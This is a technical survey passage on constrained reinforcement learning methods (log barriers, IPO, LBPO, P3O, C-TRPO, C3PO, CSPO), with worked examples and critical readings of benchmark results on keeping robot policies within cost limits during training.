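The log barrier also solves the two-action problem, where no fixed Lagrange multiplier could single out the right mixture. J and D are both 10x and the limit is 5, so the barrier objective has a single maximum at x = 0.5 − μ/10. With μ = 0.5, the agent takes the costly action 45% of the time.

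An algorithm can cross the limit despite the infinite penalty there, because gradient steps have a finite length. With μ = 0.5, the gradient at a = 0.3 is 8.1, so a single update with step size 0.03 moves the agent to a = 0.544, where the cost is 2.96 and the logarithm is undefined. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which applies the same barrier to learning from human judgements, therefore requires small steps for safety. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) call the choice of step size the main difficulty of the method. They prove that with suitable steps, every policy is feasible with high probability even when the gradients are estimated from samples.

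Keeping a margin also gives up reward when the constraint affects the best achievable reward, because the optimal policy then lies exactly on the limit. To avoid this loss, *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits each update into two parts. One improves the reward while leaving the cost unchanged to first order, and the other moves the policy towards the limit from whichever side it is on. On a simulated navigation task, the method earned more reward than the alternatives tested and stayed closer to the limit. It suits an operator who only needs the final policy to approximately meet the limit. But it treats a small violation much like a small amount of slack, so it is poorly suited to training on a real robot.

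### Interior-point policy optimisation

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) combined the log barrier with PPO in interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), which maximises PPO's clipped objective plus one logarithm for each constraint. IPO needs only first derivatives, whereas CPO also needs second derivatives. It also handles limits on average cost per step, which CPO does not support.

Their main theorem states that the barrier costs at most μ in reward for each constraint. (They write the weight as 1/t.) The one-state problem agrees with this: the losses in the table above are 0.90, 0.48, 0.10 and 0.01, each just below μ. The proof has three steps:

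1. At the maximum of the barrier objective, ∇J = λ∇D, where λ = μ/(d0 − D). The gradient of the Lagrangian at this price is therefore also zero.
2. If the policy maximises the Lagrangian at this price, the maximum is J + λ(d0 − D), which equals J + μ.
3. The maximum of the Lagrangian at any price is an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy. The best feasible reward is therefore at most J + μ.

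The second step is the weak point. A zero gradient implies a global maximum when the Lagrangian is concave, as it is in the one-state problem. For a neural network, a point with zero gradient could be only a local maximum or a saddle point, and the proof by Liu and colleagues does not rule this out. Their J is also PPO's clipped objective for a single update, so the theorem does not bound how far the final policy is from the best one.

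Liu and colleagues tested IPO on three simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. IPO achieved more reward than CPO at a lower cost in all three, although CPO converged faster. The comparison with a Lagrangian method is less informative, because Liu and colleagues attribute that method's poor result on one task to a bad choice of initial multiplier and learning rate.

Another of their experiments shows how a barrier behaves when the limit is loose. An agent collected apples and could pick up at most one bomb per episode on average. The untrained policy already satisfied this limit, with about 0.8 bombs. The number rose to about 1 under CPO and fell to about 0.25 under IPO, and both earned almost as much reward as the same kind of agent trained without a constraint. IPO reduced the number because the weight its barrier puts on the constraint never falls to zero, so training keeps favoring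 fewer bombs even when the policy is well within the limit. The extra caution barely affected reward here, but in other tasks it would reduce reward without meeting any requirement the designer had stated.

Choosing the weight μ is fairly easy because a smaller value raised both reward and cost in Liu and colleagues' tests, so a designer can search for a good value by repeated halving. However, each trial is a training run. Liu and colleagues also found that a smaller weight slowed convergence, and *CSPO* points out that it makes the gradient steeper near the limit.

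### A barrier on the Lyapunov limit

Lyapunov barrier policy optimization (LBPO) applies the barrier to the limit at each state rather than to the long-run cost. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* presents it as an alternative to the safety layer of Chow and colleagues. Because the barrier is in the objective, the trained network is the whole policy, so it can serve as the next baseline without distillation.

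LBPO uses a deterministic policy and the constant auxiliary cost ε = (1 − γ)(d0 − D(π_B)). Each update has four steps:

1. Run the baseline policy π_B with exploration noise. Use the fresh data to train a reward critic Q and a cost critic Q_D, and to estimate D(π_B), which gives ε.
2. Form the barrier objective, which is the average over the states that π_B visits of
 Q(s, π_θ(s)) + μ log( ε − [Q_D(s, π_θ(s)) − Q_D(s, π_B(s))] ).
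3. Compute the gradient g of this objective at π_θ = π_B. As in DDPG, the critics' derivatives with respect to the action pass back into the policy network.
4. Take the step that increases the linearised objective most while keeping the average KL divergence from π_B within δ:
 Δ = √(2δ/(gᵀH⁻¹g)) H⁻¹g.

The KL divergence is measured between the two policies after adding the same exploration noise to both, since it would be infinite between two different deterministic actions. H is the matrix of second derivatives of this KL divergence, as in TRPO.

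The square brackets in the second step contain the extra cost of the new action over the baseline's. As this extra cost approaches ε, the logarithm tends to minus infinity. If the algorithm maximised this objective exactly, every state would stay within its Lyapunov limit and the new policy would be feasible.

But LBPO uses only the gradient at π_B, where the new action is the baseline's own action and the brackets equal zero. The slope of the barrier term there is −(μ/ε)∇Q_D, so the gradient of the whole objective is the average of

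∇Q − (μ/ε)∇Q_D.

For this one update, the barrier is just a linear penalty on cost with weight μ/ε. Substituting the formula for ε gives a price of

μ/((1 − γ)(d0 − D(π_B))),

which is the price from an ordinary log barrier on D with weight μ/(1 − γ). With a constant auxiliary cost, then, the separate limits at each state no longer affect the direction of the update.

This helps in the two-room problem, where equal limits left safe policy iteration stuck at the same speed in both rooms. LBPO applies the same penalty coefficient in both rooms, so it can slow down in room A and speed up in room B. But the Lyapunov proof no longer applies, because it requires the new policy to respect the limit at every state, and a linear penalty does not enforce this.

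The one-state problem shows how the update can overstep. With μ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the equivalent weight is 0.5, so the balance point is again 0.452. At a = 0.3, the auxiliary cost is 0.16 and the penalty weight is 0.31, which gives the objective a slope of 1 − 0.31 × 0.6 = 0.81. Because the objective is now linear, it keeps increasing with speed, and only the KL limit stops the agent. If that limit allowed a jump to 0.6, the agent would make it and incur a cost of 3.6.

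A smaller trust region helps, but it has to be small relative to the margin. With exploration noise of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, each update changes the action by 0.014, however small the gradient is. The agent climbs to about 0.452 and then moves back and forth around it, with a cost of at most about 2.2. Reducing μ to 0.001 moves the balance point to 0.499, and one step past it can take the agent to 0.513, where the cost is 2.63.

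Once π_B is infeasible, ε is negative and the logarithm is undefined. The penalty formula would also have the wrong sign. At a = 0.6, ε is −0.11 and the weight is −0.45, so the update would reward the agent for incurring more cost. LBPO therefore needs a feasible starting policy, which the original work obtained by training on the cost alone. It also needs a recovery step if it later leaves the feasible set. Even so, in the Safety Gym environments its policies usually broke the limit less often than CPO's.

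### Exact penalties

A penalty that starts only at the limit avoids both the margin and the need for a feasible start. It replaces the constrained problem with

maximise J(θ) − κ max(0, D(θ) − d0),

where κ is a fixed weight. Feasible policies pay nothing, and infeasible ones pay κ for each unit of excess cost. Unlike the log barrier, this objective is defined for every policy.

The penalty is called exact because a finite weight can give the right answer. In the one-state problem with κ = 1.5, the slope of the objective is 10 below a = 0.5 and negative above it, so the maximum is at 0.5. With κ = 0.8 the penalty is too weak, and the agent settles at a = 0.625, with a cost of 3.91. The threshold for κ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ*, which is 1 here.

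Suppose that κ > λ*. Any infeasible policy has a positive excess D − d0, so its penalised reward is less than J − λ*(D − d0). That expression is the Lagrangian at λ*, which is at most the best feasible reward, so every infeasible policy scores below the best feasible one.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced this idea to constrained policy optimisation in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with a method called P3O. Their theorem allows κ to equal the largest multiplier, but equality is not quite enough. In the two-action problem with κ = λ* = 1, every x from 0.5 to 1 has a penalised reward of 5, so infeasible policies tie with the best feasible one. With any κ above 1, x = 0.5 is the only maximum. A later proof in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) requires κ to be strictly larger, and assumes a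 concave objective and a convex constraint. Zhang and colleagues' proof makes a similar assumption, that the solution maximises the Lagrangian, which may not hold for a neural network.

P3O estimates the excess cost from recorded data. In place of D − d0, it uses

(1 − γ)(D(πₖ) − d0) + the average of max( w Â_D, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_D ),

where w is the probability ratio from PPO, Â_D is the estimated cost advantage and ε is again PPO's clipping range. The maximum makes the estimate pessimistic. PPO's objective for reward, which takes a minimum, is pessimistic in the same way.

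These estimates use the states that the old policy visited. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to κm√δ, where κ is the weight, m is the number of constraints and δ is now the KL divergence between the policies. The weight has to exceed a multiplier that is not known in advance, but a very large weight magnifies errors. The researchers suggest increasing κ gradually up to a maximum, or rescaling the advantages so that one fixed value works across tasks.

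In a task where a four-legged robot had to run in a circle, P3O earned a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, against a limit of 50. CPO earned 214 but exceeded the limit with a cost of 58. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier stayed well within the limit at 28 but earned only 190. In a task with apples and bombs, P3O again earned the highest reward, but its cost of 0.51 was just above the limit of 0.5.

None of this makes the policies safe during training. In the one-state problem, the slope is still 10 at a = 0.499, so the agent doesn't slow down as it approaches the limit. P3O is better suited to simulators, where infeasible policies do no harm. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025), for instance, trains a humanoid robot's walking policy using a version of P3O with a separate weight for each constraint.

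Other researchers combine a finite penalty with a learned multiplier. *PPO-EAL* (2026) adds this kind of augmented Lagrangian to PPO. Its exactness result requires the multipliers to be close to their optimal values already, and it covers only points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for an optimum. A policy can satisfy those conditions without being the best one.

### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

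Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), from Milosevic and colleagues' 2024 paper, puts the barrier into the trust region and leaves the objective alone. At each update, it maximises the expected reward advantage subject to

average KL divergence + β D_φ ≤ δ,

where β is a fixed weight and D_φ is a distance that depends on cost. If u is the fraction of the current slack that the new policy is predicted to use, the logarithmic version of this distance is

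D_φ = −u − log(1 − u).

It is close to u²/2 when u is small and tends to infinity as u approaches 1. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, each update can use at most 13.5% of the remaining slack. In the one-state problem, which starts with a slack of 1.6, at least 0.37 remains after 10 updates and at least 0.02 after 30. The cost can still approach the limit when that increases the reward, but no single update can use up the slack. Because the objective is still J, the method, unlike IPO, leaves no permanent margin.

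The algorithm approximates the trust region with a quadratic function, as TRPO does. Near the limit, this approximation penalizes changes in cost much more than movement along the limit. As β approaches zero, the update converges to CPO's.

Milosevic and colleagues prove different things about three versions of the method:

- **The ideal update.** If the algorithm could use the new policy's true expected cost and solve each update exactly, every policy would be feasible, provided that the first one was.
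- **The practical update.** The algorithm has to predict the new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited. The possible violation has a bound of the same form as CPO's, but with a smaller δ, because the barrier term uses up part of the trust region. This is an improvement, but it does not guarantee feasibility.
- **The continuous limit.** With infinitely small steps and exact gradients, the policy never leaves the feasible set and converges to an optimal feasible policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a parametrisation that can represent every policy without degenerate directions. A table with separate parameters for each state meets this condition, but a typical neural network does not.

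*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) extends the same geometric approach to nonlinear objectives and convex constraints, and leaves guarantees for parametrised policies to future work.

After a violation, C-TRPO takes recovery steps until the cost falls to a chosen fraction of the limit (80% in the experiments). If recovery stopped at the limit itself, a policy that starts out unsafe could get stuck there.

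Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight simulated tasks, measuring the final cost and the excess cost summed over all the training policies. C-TRPO's reward was competitive with the best methods, its final policies were safe in the aggregate results, and its total excess cost was well below that of the other high-reward methods. They think the recovery rule may account for part of this improvement. Their ablation tests, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, suggest that the rule and the reshaped trust region both reduce violations.

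P3O had an even lower total excess cost in this comparison but earned less reward, because its final policies stayed far below the limit. This is surprising for an exact penalty, and Zhang and colleagues had found that P3O converged right at the limit. Noise in the cost estimates may explain the difference. A random overestimate can trigger the penalty even when the policy is below the limit, and a random underestimate does not offset this.

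### C3PO and the central path

The 2025 successor, Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization (C3PO), combines the shrinking steps of C-TRPO with P3O's penalty. It takes less computation than C-TRPO because it uses only PPO's first-order updates. If the current policy has slack, C3PO penalises any predicted increase in cost beyond a fraction w of that slack. If the policy is infeasible, C3PO penalises any update that fails to remove the whole excess, as P3O does, so it needs no separate recovery step. Setting w = 1 makes C3PO identical to P3O.

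The name refers to the path that the solutions of a log-barrier problem trace as μ falls to zero. In the two-room problem, the speed in room B is twice the speed in room A at every point on this path. The speeds are 0.30 in room A and 0.59 in room B at μ = 0.5, and they approach the best feasible speeds, 0.32 and 0.63, as μ falls to zero. Milosevic and colleagues argue that staying near the path matters for neural networks, because a policy that reaches the limit too early may get stuck in a poor local optimum there.

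The experiments used w = 0.05 and κ = 30 on eight tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. The table shows how often the final policies met the limit, averaged over five runs per task, and the results on two of the tasks.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Humanoid: reward, cost | PointGoal: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3PO | 6 of 8 | 5,389, 1.2 | 23.8, 37.9 |
| C-TRPO | 6 of 8 | 5,746, 12.2 | 19.3, 23.3 |
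| CPO | 3 of 8 | 5,569, 16.2 | 20.4, 28.2 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 4 of 8 | 5,814, 12.7 | 9.4, 22.5 |
| PPO with PID control | 5 of 8 | 5,877, 20.3 | 6.1, 21.8 |

The barrier-based methods met the limit more often than the others, which supports approaching it gradually. But the paper's statement that C3PO shows "strict feasibility during training" is too strong, since even C3PO's final policies exceeded the limit on two tasks. On PointGoal, where it earned its highest reward in the table, its cost was 52% over the limit.

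The Humanoid result also complicates the claim that C3PO has no permanent margin. After 10 million steps, C3PO had used less than 5% of the permitted cost and had the lowest reward of the five methods. The margin might disappear with more training, but an operator with a fixed training budget would still get less reward.

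## Do learned estimates and linear approximations break the guarantee?

The Lyapunov proof assumes exact costs and a limit at every state, but training with neural networks uses estimated costs, linearised constraints and a sample of states. Chow and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that their algorithms therefore have "no provable safety guarantee", and they say the same of CPO.

Chow and colleagues made their claims more cautious between versions. The 2019 abstract describes the algorithms as "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction" at every policy update. The 2020 abstract replaces "guaranteeing" with "enforcing" and "safe policies" with "near-safe policies". In the main text of the later version, they still say that both projections guarantee safety at every update, but add that this holds in the absence of function approximation error, the error from representing costs and values with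 neural networks.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* extends CPO's violation bound to a different kind of constraint and notes that neither version of the bound accounts for errors in the estimated advantages and costs.

### How estimation errors add up

The Lyapunov argument also shows how much damage a given error can do. Suppose the learned cost advantages are wrong by at most e in any state, and the estimate of the baseline's cost D(π_B) is too low by at most b. The algorithm computes the auxiliary cost from the estimated slack, which is too large by at most b. A policy that meets the learned limits then has a true expected cost advantage of at most

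(1 − γ)(d0 − D(π_B) + b) + e

in every state. Dividing by 1 − γ and adding D(π_B) gives

D(π) ≤ d0 + b + e/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the advantages can add 1 to the discounted cost.

An algorithm that knew e and b could compensate by tightening its limits, but it could then certify a policy with a higher constraint cost only if the estimated slack was more than b + e/(1 − γ). The slack shrinks as the policy approaches the limit, while the errors generally don't, so the algorithm would have to stop some distance from the limit. In practice, nobody knows how large e is for a neural network, especially in states the agent has rarely visited.

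Optimisation makes these errors worse. If the critic underestimates the cost of a high-reward action, that action appears to stay within the cost limit, and the update makes it more likely. The policy therefore tends to favour actions for which the critic's errors are most harmful.

### Simulated robots and an office building

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on four simulated tasks, with 10 random seeds each. In the two gathering tasks, they set different limits for the DDPG and PPO versions.

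| Task | Goal | Constraint cost | Limit | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Run fast on two legs | 1 per step at a speed above 1 | 50 | 200 |
| Point-Circle | Move around a wide circle | 1 per step outside a central strip | 7 | 65 |
| Point-Gather | Collect apples | Number of bombs hit | 4 (DDPG), 2 (PPO) | 15 |
| Ant-Gather | Collect apples on four legs | Number of bombs hit | 10 (DDPG), 5 (PPO) | Up to 500 |

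The Lyapunov-based algorithms quickly brought the cost below the limit and kept it stable, while the Lagrangian method's cost hovered around the limit. In most comparisons, the Lagrangian method either earned much less reward than one of the Lyapunov algorithms or violated the constraint during training when they did not. The exception was Point-Circle, where the Lagrangian method with DDPG earned far more reward but violated the constraint more often. With PPO, it did about as well there as the Lyapunov algorithms on both measures.

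Action projection often converged faster than parameter projection and violated the constraint less. The DDPG versions tended to learn faster than the PPO versions but were worse at meeting the constraint. Chow and colleagues attribute this to DDPG's use of data from older policies. DDPG and PPO are harder to compare on the gathering tasks because their limits differed.

These results show that the algorithms can work well after tuning. For each algorithm, the researchers searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, including whether to use recovery steps, and reported the setting with the best combination of return and constraint satisfaction. It is therefore unclear how much of the safety came from the projections rather than from recovery. The search also involved many training runs with worse settings, which would matter to anyone tuning the algorithm on a real robot.

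The navigation experiments were harder. A simulated robot with a noisy laser scanner had to reach goals 5 to 10 metres away in a 22-by-18-metre space. The constraint cost measured the energy of its collisions, with a limit of 100, so the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it. An episode counted as a success if the robot reached its goal before its cost reached this limit. Over 50 runs, the Lyapunov-based algorithms succeeded more often than unconstrained DDPG and the Lagrangian method. However, every method's average cost settled above the limit.

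Chow and colleagues blame approximation error and randomness in the task, and suggest that the limit may have been too strict. If no policy could meet it, there was no feasible baseline and the Lyapunov proof never applied. Otherwise, the algorithms failed to find a policy that could. Training a policy only to avoid collisions would help show which explanation is right.

The researchers then tested the policies in a simulated 60-by-47-metre building, with goals up to 15 metres away. All methods succeeded less often as the distance to the goal grew, but the two Lyapunov algorithms still had higher success rates and lower costs than the others.

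Finally, they ran the action-projection policy on a real Fetch robot in an office. The robot repeated 12 short trips five times, travelling 500 metres in total, and avoided fixed obstacles and people. When it couldn't find a clear path, it sometimes stopped instead of squeezing past. It also wobbled, which it had not done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor.

This is encouraging evidence that the policy transfers to a real building, but it is little evidence about safety during training, since the robot ran a policy trained in simulation. The sample is also small. Even 60 trips without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of almost 5% per trip, at the 95% confidence level.

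### Counting unsafe policies in Safety Gym

CPO did no better than simple Lagrangian methods when Ray and colleagues first tested it in Safety Gym. But they did not start CPO from a safe policy, so its guarantee did not apply at the beginning of training.

*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (the 2021 paper that introduced LBPO) tests CPO more fairly by starting every constrained method from the same policy, trained in advance to minimise cost. In each of the 12 tasks, one of three robots has to reach goals or push a box to them while avoiding obstacles. Each run lasts 20 million steps, the cost limit is 25 per episode, and the results are averages over three seeds.

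The table covers the eight tasks with the two simpler robots, Point and Car. Each cell gives the share of training policies that exceeded the limit, followed by the final return as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's. SDDPG here is the version with action projection.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SDDPG | BACKTRACK | LBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.48, 0.83 | 0.79, 0.45 | 0.78, 0.45 | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.04, 0.48 |
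| PointGoal2 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.00 | 0.94, 0.05 | 0.34, 0.03 |
| PointPush1 | 0.51, 0.66 | 0.14, 0.38 | 0.12, 0.59 | 0.19, 0.53 | 0.00, 0.68 |
| PointPush2 | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.66, 0.21 | 0.36, 0.22 | 0.77, 0.41 | 0.00, 0.36 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.56, 0.45 | 0.89, 0.08 | 0.54, 0.10 | 0.79, 0.50 | 0.03, 0.38 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.61, 0.07 | 0.57, 0.17 | 0.68, 0.21 | 0.84, 0.16 | 0.00, 0.21 |
| CarPush1 | 0.39, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.00 | 0.26, 0.43 | 0.23, 0.87 | 0.01, 0.49 |
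| CarPush2 | 0.58, 0.35 | 0.49, 0.40 | 0.23, 0.37 | 0.79, 0.40 | 0.03, 0.43 |
| Average | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.55, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.30 | 0.68, 0.45 | 0.06, 0.38 |

About half of the policies that CPO and SDDPG produced were unsafe, even though both methods are designed to keep every policy feasible. The share of unsafe policies was nearly the same for the Lagrangian method, which has no such guarantee. This fits the previous section's estimate that about half of the policies will exceed the limit when training targets it.

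In all eight tasks, LBPO violated the constraint less often than CPO and earned more reward. It earned less reward than the Lagrangian method on some tasks, most clearly on PointGoal1. Still, some of its policies were unsafe. LBPO collected 30 episodes of 1,000 steps before each update, which produced about 670 policies per run, so a 4% share means roughly 27 unsafe policies.

Every method failed on PointGoal2. Even training on cost alone did not produce a safe policy there, so LBPO started from an infeasible policy and its theory did not apply. LBPO had the fewest violations, but its final return was only 3% of PPO's.

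The other four tasks used Doggo, a four-legged robot. CPO, SDDPG and LBPO had almost no violations, but they earned less than 2% of PPO's return. A robot that barely does its task has little chance to hit anything, so these results are weak evidence of how well the methods balance reward and safety.

Several features of the experiment weaken the comparison. The original SDDPG code was not available, so the researchers wrote their own version. LBPO explored with a small, fixed amount of noise, while CPO and the Lagrangian method learned how much noise to use, which may have made their exploration riskier. The researchers used only three seeds and chose the strength of LBPO's barrier separately for some tasks. These problems seem unlikely to explain a difference as large as 79% versus 4%, but they make the smaller differences between CPO and SDDPG hard to interpret.

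The share of unsafe policies also doesn't reflect the size of each violation. A policy with a cost of 25.1 counts the same as one with a cost of 250. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* plots the cost over training, but *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) does better by tabulating both the frequency and the average size of violations.

### Do the projections do anything?

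The LBPO researchers designed BACKTRACK, a deliberately simple method, to test why CPO and SDDPG come close to meeting the constraint. If the latest policy is safe, BACKTRACK takes the step that most increases reward within a trust region, without predicting whether that step will break the cost limit. If the policy is unsafe, BACKTRACK takes a recovery step, which is the step that most reduces cost.

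In the one-state problem, with the step of 0.014 used earlier, BACKTRACK starts at a = 0.3 and increases the action until it reaches 0.498. The next step takes it to 0.512, where the cost is 2.62 and the limit is 2.5. It then steps back, and keeps alternating between the two. Half of its policies are unsafe from then on, though never by more than about 5%. (These figures leave out the cost of exploration noise.)

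The LBPO researchers argue that BACKTRACK performs about as well as CPO and SDDPG, and that recovery steps are enough to explain how those methods behave. They also found that CPO and SDDPG took many recovery steps over the first 400 updates, often about as many as BACKTRACK.

Their results support a weaker conclusion, that the projections probably prevent some violations. BACKTRACK had more unsafe policies than CPO in seven of the eight tasks above and more than SDDPG in six. On CarPush2, 79% of its policies were unsafe, compared with 49% for CPO and 23% for SDDPG. But the extra safety of CPO and SDDPG came with lower average returns than BACKTRACK's, and both methods clearly depend heavily on recovery.

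### Fewer samples for the cost critic

The researchers also tested how the methods perform with a poor cost critic. An agent starts at the centre of a plane and takes 10 steps of limited length, with some random noise. The reward and the cost both equal its distance from the centre, and the limit on total cost is 2. Moving outwards at full speed would cost more than 10, so the constraint strongly affects the best policy.

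As the number of samples for estimating the cost Q-function fell, constraint violations over 100 rounds of training rose quickly for CPO and SDDPG, but LBPO was less sensitive. The results are averages over five seeds.

This is the clearest evidence that critic error causes violations, because the experiment changes the quality of the critic and keeps the task fixed. The task is also difficult for methods that aim for the limit, since reward and cost are identical and the best policy therefore uses the whole budget. A method that keeps a margin below the limit has an obvious advantage here.

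### Later comparisons

Safety-Gymnasium, released in 2023, has largely replaced Safety Gym. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes it as keeping the original aim of testing whether agents can learn a task without sacrificing safety during training. According to *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), the newer OmniSafe library combines many environments and algorithms on one platform. With shared code, researchers less often need to rewrite each other's methods, as the LBPO researchers had to do with SDDPG.

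Barrier methods have not always done well in these newer tests. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), IPO earned higher returns than its competitors on Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks but failed to find a policy that met the limit of 25. PCPO, a variant of CPO that first improves the reward and then projects the policy back towards the feasible set, also failed to find one. One likely reason IPO failed is that a log barrier needs a feasible starting policy. LBPO had one in most of its tests, but a newly initialised network may not be feasible.

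Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent comparison in *CRAX*, a GPU-based benchmark that is up to about 200 times faster than earlier ones. They tested seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 10 seeds and 500 million steps per run. They did not include CPO, a Lyapunov method or a log barrier, so the results do not directly test those guarantees, but they do show how much a final result can leave out.

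PPO with a Lagrange multiplier produced a safe final policy in 96% of the settings, more than any other method, but it rarely earned the most reward. P3O, the exact-penalty method from the previous section, was safe in only 71% but most often had the highest reward among safe policies. CRPO, which alternates between reward steps and cost steps much as BACKTRACK does, was safe in 58%. Switching between the two objectives can work, but it seems to be an unreliable way to get even a safe final policy.

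For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far cost exceeded its limit on average during training at the easiest level, as a fraction of the limit. P3O had the highest excess on every task but one. On a task in which a humanoid robot had to obey a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the cost limit, even though its final policy was safe. In contrast, the study by Milosevic and colleagues discussed in the previous section found that P3O had a very low total excess. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so P3O's safety during training probably depends heavily on how quickly its penalty takes effect.

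The same measurements support PID control of the multiplier, on which earlier evidence was mixed. PID control led to fewer violations during training than the ordinary multiplier on every task where either had any. However, its final policies were safe in 79% of all settings, compared with 96% for the ordinary multiplier.

Agents that learned from camera images instead of direct measurements of their surroundings earned less reward and had more trouble meeting the limit. This fits the idea that poor estimates make constraints harder to enforce, though images also make the task harder to learn.

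Tomilin and colleagues' results also suggest caution about small experiments such as the LBPO comparison. They trained each method with 20 seeds and checked how precise the average would have been with fewer. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The results also depended on ordinary settings. Reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three methods on a pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader.

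### Returning to the limit without overshooting

Since violations seem hard to avoid, some researchers have worked on making recovery from them faster. With a fixed learning rate, a recovery step is larger where the cost is steeper, although a smaller step would be enough there. In the one-state problem, a policy at a = 0.6 has a cost of 3.6 and a cost gradient of 12. Gradient descent on the cost with a learning rate of 0.03 would move it to a = 0.24, far below the best feasible action of 0.5, and more than halve the reward.

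Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), from *CSPO*, scales the correction to fit the slope. Let g = D − d0 be the excess cost. The smallest change in the parameters that removes the excess, according to a linear approximation, solves

minimise ½‖Δ‖² subject to g + ∇D·Δ = 0.

The solution is

Δ = −(g/‖∇D‖²) ∇D,

whose length is g/‖∇D‖. The step is therefore short where the cost is steep and long where it is flat. In the example, it moves the policy from 0.6 to 0.508, where the cost is 2.58. Because the estimates are noisy, CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the excess at a time. With α = 0.3, the policy would move to 0.573.

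The full algorithm adds this correction to PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. While the policy is over the limit, the price on cost is effectively

λ + αg/‖∇D‖²,

and otherwise it is just λ. The correction disappears for feasible policies, so it does not change which policies satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum.

CSPO's final cost was within the limit of 25 on all nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks tested, while CPO's exceeded it on at least four. Each run had 500 epochs of 20,000 steps. The table gives the number of violations during training, which appears to count epochs over the limit, followed by the average number of epochs a method took to become safe again.

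| Task | CSPO | PPO with a multiplier | PPO with PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 66, 3.1 | 112, 7.1 | 144, 6.5 |
| PointButton | 104, 3.7 | 83, 5.1 | 125, 5.0 |
| CarGoal | 117, 4.2 | 141, 7.2 | 148, 6.1 |
| CarButton | 116, 4.5 | 214, 11.8 | 108, 12.3 |
| Ant | 123, 5.2 | 122, 14.0 | 135, 8.9 |
| Humanoid | 101, 4.9 | 140, 9.7 | 124, 6.5 |

CSPO recovered fastest on all six tasks, but it did not always have the fewest violations. On Ant, it recovered almost three times as fast as PPO with an ordinary multiplier but violated the constraint just as often. This makes sense because the correction only begins once the policy is over the limit. On PointGoal, the final cost of 23.7 does not reflect the 66 violations before it.

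CSPO's designers ran the comparison themselves, using five seeds and choosing different values of α for navigation and locomotion. They warn that CSPO relies on accurate cost gradients, which may be hard to obtain when costs are rare or change abruptly. In a large network, noise tends to increase the length of the estimated gradient, which would make the correction too weak. CSPO smooths the scaling factor over time and keeps it within fixed bounds to reduce this problem.

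### Which remedy addresses which error

Five kinds of error can make an update unsafe, and most remedies address only some of them.

| Source of error | What reduces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong cost critic | More and fresher data, or a margin below the limit | The size of the error is unknown in rarely visited states |
| Linearisation | Smaller steps, or a line search | The line search relies on the same critic and the same states |
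| Averaging over states | Smaller steps, or a separate limit at each state | Separate limits also need an accurate critic in every state |
| Noise in the measured cost | More episodes per update, or a margin | More data takes time, and a margin reduces reward |
| Distillation | A constraint in the objective or on the parameters, so that no copy is needed | The other four errors remain |

A line search detects linearisation errors, but it doesn't detect the corridor problem described earlier, because it still uses data from the old policy.

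Distillation errors affect SDDPG in particular. In the LBPO experiments, distillation took 100 rounds of training after each update. The researchers attribute SDDPG's frequent violations to distillation errors, although they did not measure these errors separately from SDDPG's others.

Recovery steps respond to all five errors because they depend on the measured cost of a policy that has already run. For the same reason, they cannot prevent the first violation. When there are several constraints, Chow and colleagues suggest reducing whichever cost is furthest over its limit.

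Noise can also delay recovery. In the one-state problem, a policy that plays a = 1 with probability 0.27 at each step, and a = 0 otherwise, has an expected cost of 2.7, above the limit of 2.5. The cost of a single run has a standard deviation of about 1, so the average of 30 runs has a standard error of about 0.19 and will fall below the limit about 14% of the time. The algorithm would then take another step towards higher reward instead of recovering. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

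A margin helps with both critic error and noise, but it must be large compared with the fluctuations in cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* illustrates the trade-off between safety and reward with a four-legged robot that has a limited battery. At most 2% of runs may exceed the energy limit. Over the second half of training, CPO exceeded it in 3% of runs on average, and none of its 30 seeds met the requirement. The paper's more conservative method averaged 0.2% and met the requirement with every seed, but its reward was 81, compared with 203 for CPO.

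## What can be proved in an unknown environment, and what it costs in data

The Lyapunov proof and CPO's violation bound both leave out sampling error, which is unavoidable when an agent learns about its environment from experience. Other theorems account for this error and give the amount of data the agent needs to come within a chosen tolerance ε of the best feasible reward. They usually hold only with high probability, because an unlucky sample can always mislead the agent.

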